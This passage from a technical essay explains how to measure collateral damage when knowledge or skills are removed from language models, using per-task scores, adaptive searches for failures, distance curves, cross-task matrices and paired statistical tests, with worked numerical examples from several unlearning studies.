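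RMU did much more general damage to Llama-3-8B. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 60.1 to 40.2 percent, so the average alone would have revealed the problem. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) calls MMLU a "sanity check", which seems about right, because a large fall means that something is wrong but a small one is little reassurance. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still reports retained ability after WMDP unlearning as a single MMLU figure.

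An average can also exaggerate collateral damage if it includes the target. When Li and colleagues removed international and professional law from Zephyr-7B, MMLU fell from 58.6 to 50.8 percent. Part of that fall was intended, because the full benchmark includes both subjects, so the evaluator should leave them out of the average. The removal also did real collateral damage to jurisprudence, which the model was supposed to keep but which fell from 71.3 to 32.4 percent.

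### What a small average loss can mean

SCALPEL does far better than DiffMean on the distant measures, so its results are harder to interpret. It trains a rank-2 LoRA correction to make right and wrong answers to the target questions equally likely, while a second loss term keeps its effect on general text small. After SCALPEL removed analogical reasoning, the 24-task average fell from 0.50 to 0.48.

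A fall of 0.02 over 24 tasks is a total loss of 48 percentage points. All of these patterns would produce it:

- Every task loses 2 points.
- One task loses 48 points and the other 23 do not change.
- Twelve tasks lose 8 points each and twelve gain 4.

A developer would probably accept the first pattern and reject the second. Fu and colleagues publish only the averages, so a reader cannot tell which occurred. The fall may also be mostly chance, because each task has only about 50 questions.

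The result for mathematics is odder. Accuracy on the target fell from 100 percent to zero, but the 24-task average, which includes mathematics, rose from 0.497 to 0.516. If the model's written mathematics answers had also gone from all right to all wrong, the other 23 tasks would have had to gain about 6 points each to produce that average. It seems more likely that the two tests measured different things. The target test compares the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer, while the 24-task test grades what the model writes. The model may still have been able to write some correct answers, or it may never have written many. Separate mathematics scores from the 24-task test would have shown which was true.

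The evaluator should publish the score on every task, set a tolerance for each task as well as for the average, and name the task with the largest loss. If the tolerance is 5 points per task, the first pattern passes and the second fails, even though their averages are identical.

### Looking for failures that no benchmark covers

Even a complete list of scores covers only the questions someone thought to include. Ko and colleagues used two methods to find what they call knowledge holes, which are harmless questions that the original model answers well and the edited model answers badly.

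The first method builds questions from keywords. Ko and colleagues extracted four keywords from each of 50 harmful texts about subjects such as drugs and weapons, then had a language model write harmless questions about those keywords. For example, if a text described mixing two chemicals, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. After they discarded invalid questions and those that overlapped with the forget data, 161 remained. They did the same with 200 biology texts for RMU, which left 105 questions.

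The second method is an adaptive search. A separate language model writes questions, the edited model answers them, and a judge scores the result. The question writer earns the highest reward, 10 points, when a valid question gets a gibberish answer, and nothing when the question is invalid. It also earns a bonus for variety. Reinforcement learning then trains it to write questions that the edited model answers badly. Ko and colleagues kept only the questions that earned the full 10 points, then removed overlapping and near-identical ones.

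The table shows the share of answers that received the lowest mark, 1 out of 10. GAKL is gradient ascent with a term that keeps predictions on the retain data close to the original model's, and NPOGD is NPO with ordinary training on the retain data.

| Method | Keyword questions, % very poor | Searched questions, % very poor | MMLU, before and after | MT-Bench, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
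| LLMU | 38.5 | 89.4 | 53.5, 51.2 | 6.70, 5.08 |
| GAKL | 75.2 | 89.4 | 53.5, 51.6 | 6.70, 5.49 |
| NPOGD | 31.7 | 82.3 | 53.5, 53.6 | 6.70, 6.04 |
| RMU | 45.7 | 98.7 | 58.5, 57.4 | 7.26, 6.96 |

The original models gave very poor answers to at most 1 percent of either set. The paper's two headline figures, 75.2 and 98.7 percent, come from different methods, models and forget data, so the gap between them does not measure the benefit of searching.

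More importantly, the 98.7 percent was measured on questions selected because the edited model failed on them, so it is not a failure rate for ordinary use. Suppose an edited model fails on one question in a thousand. A search that tries 100,000 questions and keeps the failures will return about 100, and the model will fail on nearly all of them when asked again. If it failed on one question in ten, the search would return many more questions, but the percentage would be much the same. The figure does show that the failures are repeatable and that the original model does not share them.

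The keyword figures better indicate how often the edited model fails, because Ko and colleagues chose those questions without looking at its answers. GAKL failed on three quarters of them. But the questions were all based on words in harmful texts, so the failure rate on everyday requests is probably lower.

Some failures are surprisingly far from the target. After the removal of harmful content, the NPOGD model broke down when asked how to catch a butterfly, and the GAKL model broke down when asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible. For all three methods used on that content, the questions found by the search covered food, entertainment and folklore. With RMU, they were nearly all about viruses, vaccines and related research, which are close to the target. A good set of virology questions would have revealed the same weakness without a search.

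Ko and colleagues describe the changes on standard benchmarks as modest. That is fair for MMLU, but MT-Bench ratings fell by 0.7 to 1.6 points for the three methods other than RMU, which should worry any developer. A fixed suite with a test of long-form writing would have given some warning here, but not in every case. When they repeated LLMU three times, changing all the weights instead of using LoRA, MT-Bench averaged 6.62, almost the same as before unlearning, but 21 to 24 percent of the answers to keyword questions were very poor, depending on the judge.

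### Fixed tests or adaptive search

A fixed suite gives every model the same questions, so its scores are comparable between methods and easy to interpret as rates. But it can miss whatever its designers did not think of, and developers can tune a model to pass it.

An adaptive search can find such gaps, but its results depend on the judge, the starting questions and how long it runs. It may also find failures in almost any model. Ko and colleagues tested an early version of their LLMU model that still produced harmful content 54 percent of the time. It averaged 7.16 on the keyword questions, close to the original model's 7.26, but the search found questions on which it averaged 1.7. To judge whether such a result is alarming, an evaluator should run the same search on the original model for the same length of time and compare the number of failures.

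Fixed questions can also target likely weak points. You et al. took general patterns from the answers in their forget data, such as step-by-step instructions, and applied them to harmless topics. After unlearning with RMU, the image model LLaVA-1.5-7B kept its scores on two standard benchmarks and lost about a fifth of its score on another, VizWiz, while the average quality of its answers to these harmless requests fell from 7.17 to 1.47 out of 10. Because the researchers did not select the requests for failure, this is stronger evidence of widespread damage than a high failure rate on questions found by searching for failures, though it applies only to requests with those patterns.

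Searching is also useful after a repair. Three times, Ko and colleagues added the questions they had found to the retain data and reran LLMU. Each time, a new search found new questions, and the model answered 87 to 95 percent of them very poorly. The repair helped with the old questions, so an evaluator who reused those would have overestimated its success.

Evaluators should therefore use the fixed suite to judge whether a removal passes, and the search to find tasks to add to the suite. Suppose a search finds that the model without Python writes nonsense when asked for a pancake recipe. The evaluator can then write 200 ordinary requests for recipes, without looking at the edited model's answers, and give them to both models. If the original model fails on 4 and the edited model fails on 64, the removal has raised the failure rate on recipes by 30 percentage points, and the evaluator should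 add recipes to the suite for future tests.

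## Measuring damage across the whole range of similarity

Tests of close and distant tasks leave out everything in between. Suppose two developers each remove Python from the same model. Both edited models lose 12 points on Java and nothing on holiday conversation, so an evaluator who runs only those two tests would rate them equal. Three more tests could reveal a large difference:

| Task | Loss after the first removal (points) | Loss after the second removal (points) |
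| --- | --- | --- |
| Java | 12 | 12 |
| Database queries | 3 | 11 |
| Spreadsheet formulas | 1 | 10 |
| Logic puzzles | 0 | 8 |
| Holiday conversation | 0 | 0 |

The first removal did little harm outside general-purpose programming languages, but the second harmed almost every task that requires exact reasoning, so even people who never program would notice.

Evaluators can fill this gap with a distance curve or a cross-task matrix. A distance curve plots the accuracy lost on each of many topics after one removal against that topic's distance from the target. A cross-task matrix covers several removals, with a row for each removed task and columns showing the resulting change on every task.

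### Building a distance curve

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, built distance curves for the removal of hazardous biology. They started from the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP and automated the rest:

1. A language model reads each question and names its topic in the style of a Wikipedia title. A question about how anthrax toxin is produced becomes *Bacillus anthracis*. This gave 584 different topics.
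2. An embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that similar texts get similar vectors, processes every article in the English Wikipedia. For each topic, a search program then lists the 1,000 nearest articles in order.
3. The language model extracts five to ten facts from each article and writes five four-option questions about them.
4. The original and edited models answer all the questions, and the evaluator averages the lost accuracy at each distance.

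The result was 352,961 different questions, with about 2,700 at each of the 999 distances.

Let *A*₀(*t*) be the original model's accuracy on topic *t*, and *A*₁(*t*) the edited model's. The height of the curve at distance *x* is

*R*(*x*) = average of [*A*₀(*t*) − *A*₁(*t*)] over all topics *t* at distance *x*.

Suppose three topics lie at distance 5. The original model scores 80, 90 and 70 percent on them, and the edited model scores 60, 80 and 70 percent. The losses are 20, 10 and 0 points, so *R*(5) is 10 points.

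Rinberg and colleagues measured distance in two ways. One is the article's rank in the search results. The other is the cosine similarity between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Their example of what the ranks mean uses the topic *Influenza B virus*:

| Rank | Typical articles |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10 | Influenza, H3N2 |
| 10–50 | Avian influenza, viral pneumonia |
| 50–100 | Rhinovirus, enterovirus |
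| 100–250 | Virus-like particle |
| 250–500 | Herd immunity, DNA sequencing |
| Over 500 | Lists of films, Berkeley DB (database software) |

### What the curves look like

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight removal methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The original model scored well at every distance from the target. With nearly every method, the edited model did worst near the target and recovered further away, though the curves differed in shape. GradDiff caused large losses at all distances, as did TAR, which is meant to stop anyone from restoring the lost knowledge by retraining. With ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that is ignorant of the subject, accuracy recovered smoothly. RR and PB&J, which redirect or delete parts of the internal representations, left accuracy on the furthest topics close to the original. That is hard to reconcile with Rinberg and colleagues' conclusion that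 all eight methods did noticeable damage far from the target. Earlier work had tested the same methods on MMLU and reported only minimal losses.

They then repeated ELM on three more model families, Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, and got nearly identical curves. They conclude that the curve depends mostly on the method. The evidence for this is good for ELM but thin for RMU, which they repeated only on Zephyr-7B, and they did not repeat the other six methods. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* reports that RMU lowered MMLU accuracy far more on Llama-3-8B than on Zephyr-7B, which is evidence against their conclusion. Different settings might explain that difference, but a developer should not rely on a curve measured on another model.

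The curve also changes during a removal. Rinberg and colleagues tested eight versions of the model that its creators had saved during the process. Under RMU, accuracy kept falling from one version to the next, while under ELM it fell sharply and then partly recovered. Evaluators comparing two methods should therefore pick versions with similar target scores.

Rinberg and colleagues found that the edited models did much worse on the original WMDP questions than on questions about the nearest Wikipedia articles. They call this the "bomb-next-door" gap and take it as evidence that the methods suppress particular questions more than the knowledge behind them. This fits what Paul and colleagues found with new questions about the same claims. But part of the gap may exist because WMDP questions require specialist knowledge, while a question based on a Wikipedia article may be easier for any model.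 Comparing how much each score fell, instead of the scores themselves, would account for this. The gap is also much smaller when distance is measured by cosine similarity instead of rank, because ranking exaggerates small differences among the closest articles.

A loss near the target may be intended rather than collateral. The nearest article to *2001 anthrax attacks* is *Anthrax weaponization*, which the developer presumably wanted to remove. The formula treats every topic alike, so the evaluator should label each one as target, disputed or kept, and draw the curve from the kept topics only. The curve also includes losses that would occur even if the model were retrained without the target, as Dolgova and Stich note of such studies. A second curve, from a small model trained with and without the target, would give a rough idea of their size.

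### Checking the questions

Language models wrote all the questions, so Rinberg and colleagues paid 61 online workers for more than 5,200 judgements about them. When workers saw a topic and two articles, one among the ten nearest to the topic and one distant, they picked the closer article 85 to 97 percent of the time. When both articles were distant, they did no better than chance. The distances are therefore meaningful in wide bands like those in the influenza table, but not for small differences such as rank 300 versus rank 310.

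Workers answered 71 to 76 percent of the questions correctly when they could see the facts behind them, and 46 to 48 percent when they could not. So the questions depend on the facts, and their difficulty hardly varied with distance. However, the only biology questions in this check were those a language model had classified as easy, so nobody has checked the specialist ones this way.

The right answer is B or C in 82 percent of the questions, a flaw that shuffling the answer options would fix. A badly damaged model would score 44 percent if it always picked C and 10 percent if it always picked A. Rinberg and colleagues argue that the imbalance does not affect the measured losses, because both models answer the same questions. That is true only if removing the task does not change the model's preference for particular letters.

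Rinberg and colleagues' handling of repeated articles is a more serious problem. Each question appears at almost eight distances on average, because the same article is a neighbour of many topics. The article on the mumps virus is the sixth-nearest to *Virion host shutoff*, and it might be the 800th-nearest to some other topic. The removal targeted all the topics at once, so mumps is close to a target, but its loss would count at rank 800 as well as at rank 6. If a fifth of the articles at rank 800 were like this and lost 15 points each, the curve would show a loss of 3 points there even if the unrelated articles had lost nothing. The curves may therefore exaggerate the damage to distant articles. Rinberg and colleagues considered using only the smallest distance for each article but chose the simpler method. The smallest distance seems clearly better for a removal with many targets.

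### When text similarity is the wrong distance

Text similarity can be badly misleading when a name is ambiguous. One of the WMDP topics is Agent Orange, the herbicide that the US military used in Vietnam. Its nearest article in the RippleBench list is about an album called *Agent Orange*, and the next is about a food dye, Citrus Red 2. Other military herbicides come third. The word "orange", blood oranges and the colour orange are all in the first seven. A model that has lost its knowledge of herbicides would probably still know about the album, so the near end of the curve would understate the damage.

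Another weakness of ranks is that they depend on how many articles a subject has. Rinberg and colleagues point out that the 400th-nearest article to influenza may still be closely related, while for the Hadza people of Tanzania the 50th may already be off the subject. Cosine similarity largely avoids this problem, but the album is a close neighbour under either measure.

Even a sensible measure of relatedness may be a poor predictor of where damage occurs. *PrivUn* (2026) found that removing some people's personal data from a model also affected other people's data, but the effect did not follow explicit relationships such as social networks. A curve of damage against social closeness could therefore be almost flat even if the damage was concentrated on certain people.

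Distance inside the model may be a better choice, since Xu, Qu and colleagues found that answers to the internally closest examples changed most. Similarly, *GONE* (2026) reports that after a removal, the model assigned about 10 percent less probability to the right answer for the quarter of retained facts most similar to the target than for the least similar quarter. However, this compares only probabilities after the removal, so part of the difference could have existed before.

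An evaluator who is unsure which measure of distance to use can plot the same losses against two or three. The most useful measure separates damaged tasks from undamaged ones most clearly. It is best to choose the measure using one removal and confirm it on another, because one of several measures is likely to fit well by luck.

When the removed task is a skill, the questions have to change too. Articles near *Python (programming language)* are about other languages, but a question about who designed Java does not test whether the model can write Java. The evaluator could collect about thirty tasks, from Ruby exercises to recipes, and order them by how similar the model's internal representations of them are to its representations of Python exercises. Each task would need enough questions to be scored separately. If the score for spreadsheet formulas fell far more after Python was removed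 than the scores for other tasks at a similar distance, spreadsheet formulas would probably share something with Python that the chosen distance does not capture.

### Comparing damage with forgetting

RippleBench studies one target in detail. In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) varied the target and kept everything else fixed. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subject clusters and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. Using three methods, they removed each of the 100 sets separately from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For every edited model, they measured how much perplexity rose on the forget set, other passages from the same cluster, and passages from the other nine clusters.

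With gradient ascent on the Llama model, average perplexity rose to 5.20 times its original value on the forget data, 3.80 times on the same subject and 2.42 times on other subjects. The ranking of these three was the same for all six combinations of model and method. The increase on other subjects is equivalent to 0.88 nats, almost 18 times the 0.05 nats that Proud and Fram allowed on general text. But Su and colleagues used gradient ascent without retain data, and a method that protects other text should do less damage.

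They also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages and gave them to the same Llama models.

| Questions about | Before, % | After, % | Fall (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The forget data | 61.4 | 52.1 | 9.3 |
| The same subject | 57.9 | 54.3 | 3.6 |
| Other subjects | 59.0 | 56.2 | 2.9 |

The order is the same again, but the same subject and other subjects differ by only 0.7 points, so the evidence for a decay beyond the forget data is weaker here. The removal also mostly failed, since the model still answered 52.1 percent of the questions about the forget data even though its perplexity on that data had risen about fivefold.

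Comparing methods by these numbers alone would be unfair, because a weak method does little damage simply by doing little. Su and colleagues therefore divide the damage by the forgetting:

damage ratio = ln(kept perplexity after / before) ÷ ln(target perplexity after / before).

The logarithm of perplexity is the model's average prediction error, so the ratio compares the errors that the removal added to each text. It is 0 if the kept text is unharmed and 1 if both texts suffer equally. A value above 1 means that the removal harmed the kept text more than its target. The averages for gradient ascent on Llama give

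same subject: ln 3.80 / ln 5.20 = 1.335 / 1.649 ≈ 0.81

other subjects: ln 2.42 / ln 5.20 = 0.884 / 1.649 ≈ 0.54.

These are approximate, because the average of many ratios is not exactly the ratio of the averages.

Now suppose a gentler method raises perplexity by 10 percent on the target and 5 percent on other subjects. Its damage ratio is ln 1.05 / ln 1.10, or 0.51, so it is hardly more selective than gradient ascent. It looks almost harmless because its overall effect is weaker. This case is realistic, since the other two methods Su and colleagues tested, NPO and UNDIAL, raised perplexity on the forget data by only 5 to 65 percent.

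The damage ratio can mislead when the forgetting is extreme. If a developer raised perplexity on the target a thousandfold while perplexity on other subjects stayed at 2.42 times its original value, the ratio would drop to 0.13, although the model would be just as damaged. When there is almost no forgetting, the ratio is unstable because small random changes in the denominator can change it a lot. The evaluator should always report the loss on the kept text alongside the ratio.

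### Predicting damage before the removal

Su and colleagues also tried to predict the damage ratio without removing anything. For each pair of forget data and test text, they calculated 80 features, such as the length and variety of each text and the distance between their average embeddings. They then trained three standard statistical models on these features.

They tested the predictors on subjects left out of training. First they trained on eight of nine subjects and predicted the damage to the ninth, leaving out each in turn. Then they predicted the damage to a tenth subject that they had kept aside throughout. The table shows R², the share of the variation in damage that the predictions account for. A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. Each row shows the predictor that did best in the first test.

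| Model and method | Nine subjects in turn | Tenth subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Su and colleagues also highlight the predictor that worked best on the tenth subject, which gives higher figures. But a developer would have to choose a predictor before seeing the result, so the lower figures are more realistic. They are still good enough to help decide which kept subjects to test first. On the tenth subject, these predictions of the ratio were wrong by 0.05 to 0.09 on average.

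It is less clear how well the predictor ranks the risks, which matters most for that purpose. For UNDIAL, Su and colleagues report rank correlations (1 is a perfect ordering) of 0.86 to 0.90 across the two models in one place and 0.59 for Llama in another, apparently for the same test. In the second set of results, the distance between average embeddings alone did as well as all 80 features for UNDIAL, but not for the other two methods.

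Training the predictor took 90 removals for each model and method, so training one makes sense only for a developer who expects many removal requests. Someone removing Python once could instead rank the kept tasks by embedding distance, or take the single step of gradient ascent that Dolgova and Stich suggest. The work on prediction also covers only perplexity and passages of text, so it may not carry over to skills.

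### Reading a cross-task matrix

Su and colleagues tested each edited model on all ten subjects, so they could also build a matrix showing how much each removal harmed each subject. For both NPO and UNDIAL on Llama, removing a subject harmed that subject most. But removing some subjects also did broad damage to the rest, and some subjects were more easily harmed than others. A distance curve doesn't show these differences because it averages over them.

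Each cell of the matrix is

change(*i*, *j*) = (score on task *j* after removing task *i*) − (original score on task *j*).

The diagonal, where *i* and *j* are the same, contains the intended losses. Everything else should be near zero. Here is an invented example, in percentage points:

| Removed task | Python | Java | Mathematics | Spanish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python | −38 | −21 | −6 | 0 |
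| Java | −9 | −30 | −5 | 0 |
| Mathematics | −12 | −11 | −52 | −1 |
| Spanish | −1 | −1 | −5 | −45 |

A row shows how one removal affected every task, and a column shows how every removal affected one task. In the mathematics column, the score fell 6 points when Python was removed and 5 when Spanish was removed, so most of the loss in the Python row probably comes from the removal method, or from mathematics being easy to disrupt. A developer who read only the Python row might instead conclude that Python and mathematics share some skill.

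The matrix is also asymmetric. Removing Python lowered the Java score by 21 points, but removing Java lowered the Python score by only 9. Perhaps the model learned most of its programming from Python and relies on it when writing Java. But the Python removal was also stronger, lowering the score on its target by 38 points, compared with 30 for the Java removal. Dividing each loss by the loss on the target gives 0.55 for Java and 0.30 for Python, so the difference in strength explains only a little of the asymmetry. An original score near chance, or broader forget data for one language, could also produce an asymmetry.

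### Removing one language of seven

Li, Sun and Weng, whose work on removing Python began this subject, also built a matrix for seven human languages. They used Llama-3-8B and MLQA, a benchmark in which the model reads a passage and answers a question about it. For each cell, they used the passages in one language as the forget data and recorded the percentage by which the score in another language fell.

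Their neuron-shifting method removed English, Spanish or Hindi without much harm to the other languages. But removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also significantly reduced performance in at least one other language. MMLU scores fell by less than 5 percent after every removal. A developer who removed German and tested only MMLU would have missed the damage to other languages, because MMLU is in English.

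That makes the result for English rather odd. A model that had lost English could not answer MMLU questions, yet the tested model's score hardly changed. The method must have removed something narrower, perhaps the ability to answer questions about passages like those in the forget data. The same may be true of the other six languages, and asking the model to write a letter in German, for example, would help to check.

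Their other method, which only blocks answers, did less harm to the other languages, as one would expect. The matrix may make both methods look somewhat better than they are, because Li, Sun and Weng ran each experiment three times and reported the best result.

When the target is a set of facts, the evaluator needs two matrices. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) made the model Aya-Expanse-8B forget two of TOFU's invented authors in one of ten languages, then asked about them in all ten. Losses outside the diagonal of this first matrix are welcome, because a developer who deletes someone's data in English wants it gone in French too. The second matrix covers the authors that the model should remember, and any loss there is collateral damage. Both kinds of loss were greatest in the language of the removal. Three removal methods produced similar patterns,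 with correlations of 0.77 to 0.92 between their matrices of forgetting.

The pattern was less clear on general text. Farashah and colleagues measured the rise in perplexity in each language, and in four of the ten rows it was larger in another language than in the one used for unlearning. Unlearning in English or French raised perplexity most in Indonesian, Hindi in Farsi, and Korean in Japanese. But these are absolute rises, which can easily be larger for a language that starts with high perplexity. The perplexity ratio that Su and colleagues use would give a fairer comparison.

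There are at least two explanations for which languages affect each other. Farashah and colleagues found that syntactic similarity was the best predictor. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) instead emphasises shared scripts and language families, and attributes the asymmetries to how much of each language the model saw in training. An evaluator with a limited budget should probably include languages close to the target in each of these ways.

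### A matrix of hazardous subjects

*Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, November 2026) includes a small matrix for biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Its method, LOCUS, finds the parts of the model that matter most for the target and edits only those, avoiding directions that general abilities depend on. The table shows the changes for Qwen3-8B on the WMDP questions, in percentage points. The last column is the loss over five general benchmarks, as a percentage of the original performance.

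| Removed subject | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | General loss, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | −27.0 | −0.5 | −0.6 | 3.8 |
| Cybersecurity | −0.7 | −21.8 | −0.8 | 4.1 |
| Chemistry | −0.5 | −0.7 | −21.0 | 3.9 |

Outside the diagonal, every loss is between 0.5 and 0.8 points, about the same as the variation between repeated runs. Removing biology lowered the chemistry score by 0.6 points and removing chemistry lowered the biology score by 0.5, but that difference is too small to interpret. Das and Roy tested on a fifth of the questions in each subject, so 0.5 points in biology is little more than one question per run.

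The other hazardous subjects lost about 1 percent of their original scores, while the general benchmarks lost about 4 percent. If damage always decreased with distance from the target, the other hazardous subjects should have lost more than the general benchmarks. But the hazardous subjects may not be very close to each other. Das and Roy measured the overlap between the main directions that represent each pair of subjects and found values of 0.08 to 0.10. Identical directions would score 1, and unrelated directions would score about 0.004 in Qwen3-8B, so the subjects overlap slightly. Ordinary virology and school chemistry are probably much closer to the targets, but the matrix has no columns for them. Its near-zero losses show that the method can separate three hazardous subjects, but they are weak evidence that it spares the harmless knowledge nearest to each one.

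Adding a column takes little work because it only requires testing existing models on another task. Adding a row takes much more, since it requires another removal. A full matrix of the 57 MMLU subjects would take 57 removals. A developer who wants to remove only Python could use two or three rows and many columns. The rows would be Python, a close task such as Java, and an unrelated one such as Spanish, all removed with the same method and to a similar degree. If spreadsheet formulas fall by 10 points in the Python row and by 9 in the Spanish row, adding spreadsheet examples to the retain data may not fix the underlying problem, and the developer should first try a gentler removal method.

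## Telling real damage from noise

If removing Spanish lowers a model's mathematics score by 5 percentage points on a 50-question test, the model has answered only two or three more questions wrong, which could easily be chance. The same drop on a 14,000-question test is almost certainly real damage. The evaluator needs to know how large a drop could occur by chance, and how large a real loss the test could have missed.

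### How uncertain a score is

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its designers could have asked, and another sample would give a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. For an accuracy of *p* on *n* questions, it is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be √(SE₁² + SE₂²). The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured difference, and it contains the true difference in about 95 percent of cases. If the interval includes zero, the difference is not significant at the 5 percent level.

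Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, used SimNPO, a variant of NPO, to remove knowledge of invented authors from Llama-3.2-3B. They trained with and without an extra term that pushes the representations of the forget data away from those of the retain data. The model trained without the term passed 74 of the 164 coding problems in HumanEval (0.451), and the model trained with it passed 68 (0.415). Both models had undergone a removal, so the difference measures the effect of the extra term, but the same arithmetic applies when comparing an original model with an edited one.

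The standard error is about 0.039 for each score and about 0.055 for the difference, so the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about −0.145 to +0.07. The fall is not significant, and Tang and Khanna read their results as evidence that general abilities survived. But the interval also includes a loss of 14 points, almost a third of the model's coding score.

### Comparing the models question by question

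The calculation above treats the scores as if each model had answered different questions. Models usually answer the same ones and tend to find the same ones hard, so much of the variation cancels out. The paired method uses this by counting *b*, the answers that were right before and wrong after, and *c*, those that were wrong before and right after. The fall is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

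√[(*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)²] / √*n*.

All of the following cases would produce the fall from 74 to 68 correct answers:

| Answers lost | Answers gained | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) | Probability by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0 | 1.5 | −6.5 to −0.8 | 2% |
| 14 | 8 | 2.8 | −9.2 to +1.9 | 14% |
| 40 | 34 | 5.2 | −13.9 to +6.6 | 28% |

The last column comes from the exact one-sided McNemar test, which calculates how often a fair coin would give at least that many losses among the changed answers. In the second row, 22 answers changed, and 22 coin tosses give 14 or more heads 14 percent of the time. The fall would be significant in the first row, but Tang and Khanna's table lists only the totals, so a reader cannot tell which row is closest to the truth.

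Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend this paired test for checking whether a faster or compressed version of a model has lost accuracy. They calculate that if accuracy is about 50 percent and 10 percent of answers change, ignoring the pairing makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large. Compression lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 0.79 points across several benchmarks. The unpaired calculation could not distinguish this drop from chance, but the paired test gave a p-value below 0.00002.

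Some of the remaining noise comes from the answers. A model that samples its output may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between answers to the same question.

Averaging several answers to each question reduces only the noise from randomness in the models' answers, but Wang finds that this is usually the larger source of noise when comparing two models on the same questions. For typical pairs of models on HumanEval, a difference has to reach about 11 points to be significant without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and only 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging. For a small coding benchmark, generating more answers is therefore a good alternative to writing more problems.

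### Answers that change while the score stays level

Counting lost and gained answers can also reveal changes that don't show up in the score. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues called such changes "flips" in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) and found many of them in compressed models whose accuracy had barely changed. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026). The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of these comparisons, but some answers had changed in 128 of those 145. In the most extreme case, on a test of 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

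Not every flip is damage, because flips also occur when nobody has altered the model, as Kübler and colleagues point out. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which requests they process together, and this can change an answer even when the model does no random sampling. The evaluator should therefore run the original model twice and count the flips between the two runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, comparing two samples from the same model.

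Suppose 9 percent of answers change between two runs of the original model and 10 percent change after Python is removed, with as many correct answers lost as gained. The removal has probably had little effect on the task being tested. If 30 percent change, the model has changed considerably even if its score is the same, and the evaluator should check whether the lost answers have something in common. For example, they might all involve recursion, while the gains are spread across everything else.

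### Setting a tolerance and choosing the sample size

The tolerance (the largest acceptable loss on a kept task), like the boundary of the target, should be set before testing. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original and found no numerical margin stated in advance for any of them. A sensible tolerance depends on what users would notice. If the original model solves 40 percent of Java exercises, a loss of 3 percentage points means the changed model fails about one in 13 of the exercises the original solved.

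The tolerance then determines how many questions the test needs. To detect a true fall of δ at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power, meaning four times out of five, the evaluator needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* / δ².

For an unpaired comparison, *V* is 2*p*(1 − *p*). For a paired one, *V* is roughly the share of answers that change. At 60 percent accuracy, this gives:

| Fall to detect (points) | Questions, unpaired | Questions, paired, 10% of answers change | Questions, paired, 20% change |
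| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37,700 | 7,800 | 15,700 |
| 2 | 9,400 | 2,000 | 3,900 |
| 3 | 4,200 | 870 | 1,700 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 310 | 630 |

Halving the fall to be detected quadruples the number of questions, so a tolerance of 1 point is rarely practical.

These numbers are for detecting damage, but a developer who wants to release the model has to show that any damage is small. As Singh stresses, finding no significant difference does not show this, because a small enough test will find none in almost any model. The evaluator should instead calculate a 90 percent interval for the loss (1.645 standard errors either side of the estimate). The task passes if the largest loss in the interval is within the tolerance, and fails if the whole interval is beyond it. Otherwise, the result is undecided.

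With 14 answers lost and 8 gained on HumanEval, the pessimistic end of the confidence interval is a loss of 8.3 points. The model would pass with a tolerance of 10 points, but with a tolerance of 3 the result would be undecided and the evaluator would need more problems.

For 80 percent power, this kind of test needs about

*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × *V* / (tolerance − true loss)².

If 10 percent of answers change and the tolerance is 3 points, that is about 690 questions when the removal does no harm at all, and about 1,550 when it really costs 1 point. (Singh applies the same formula to a two-sided test, which also rules out large gains. For that test it gives only about 60 percent power, but for the one-sided test here it is right.)

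The share of answers that change is hard to guess. In Singh's collection it was typically 14 percent on MMLU but 4.8 percent on GPQA, a much harder science benchmark, so MMLU needs almost three times as many questions for the same margin of error. Singh gives no figure for HumanEval or MBPP, and removing a task may well change more answers than compression does. The evaluator could get a rough figure from a pilot with a couple of hundred questions.

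Kübler and colleagues suggest saving effort by dropping questions whose answers are unlikely to change. This let them cut MMLU-Pro by almost half while keeping most of the questions whose answers did change. Doing the same when testing for collateral damage seems risky, because compression mostly disturbs answers the model was already unsure of, while a removal can destroy knowledge it was sure of, as RMU did with virology.

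### Why close tasks need this most

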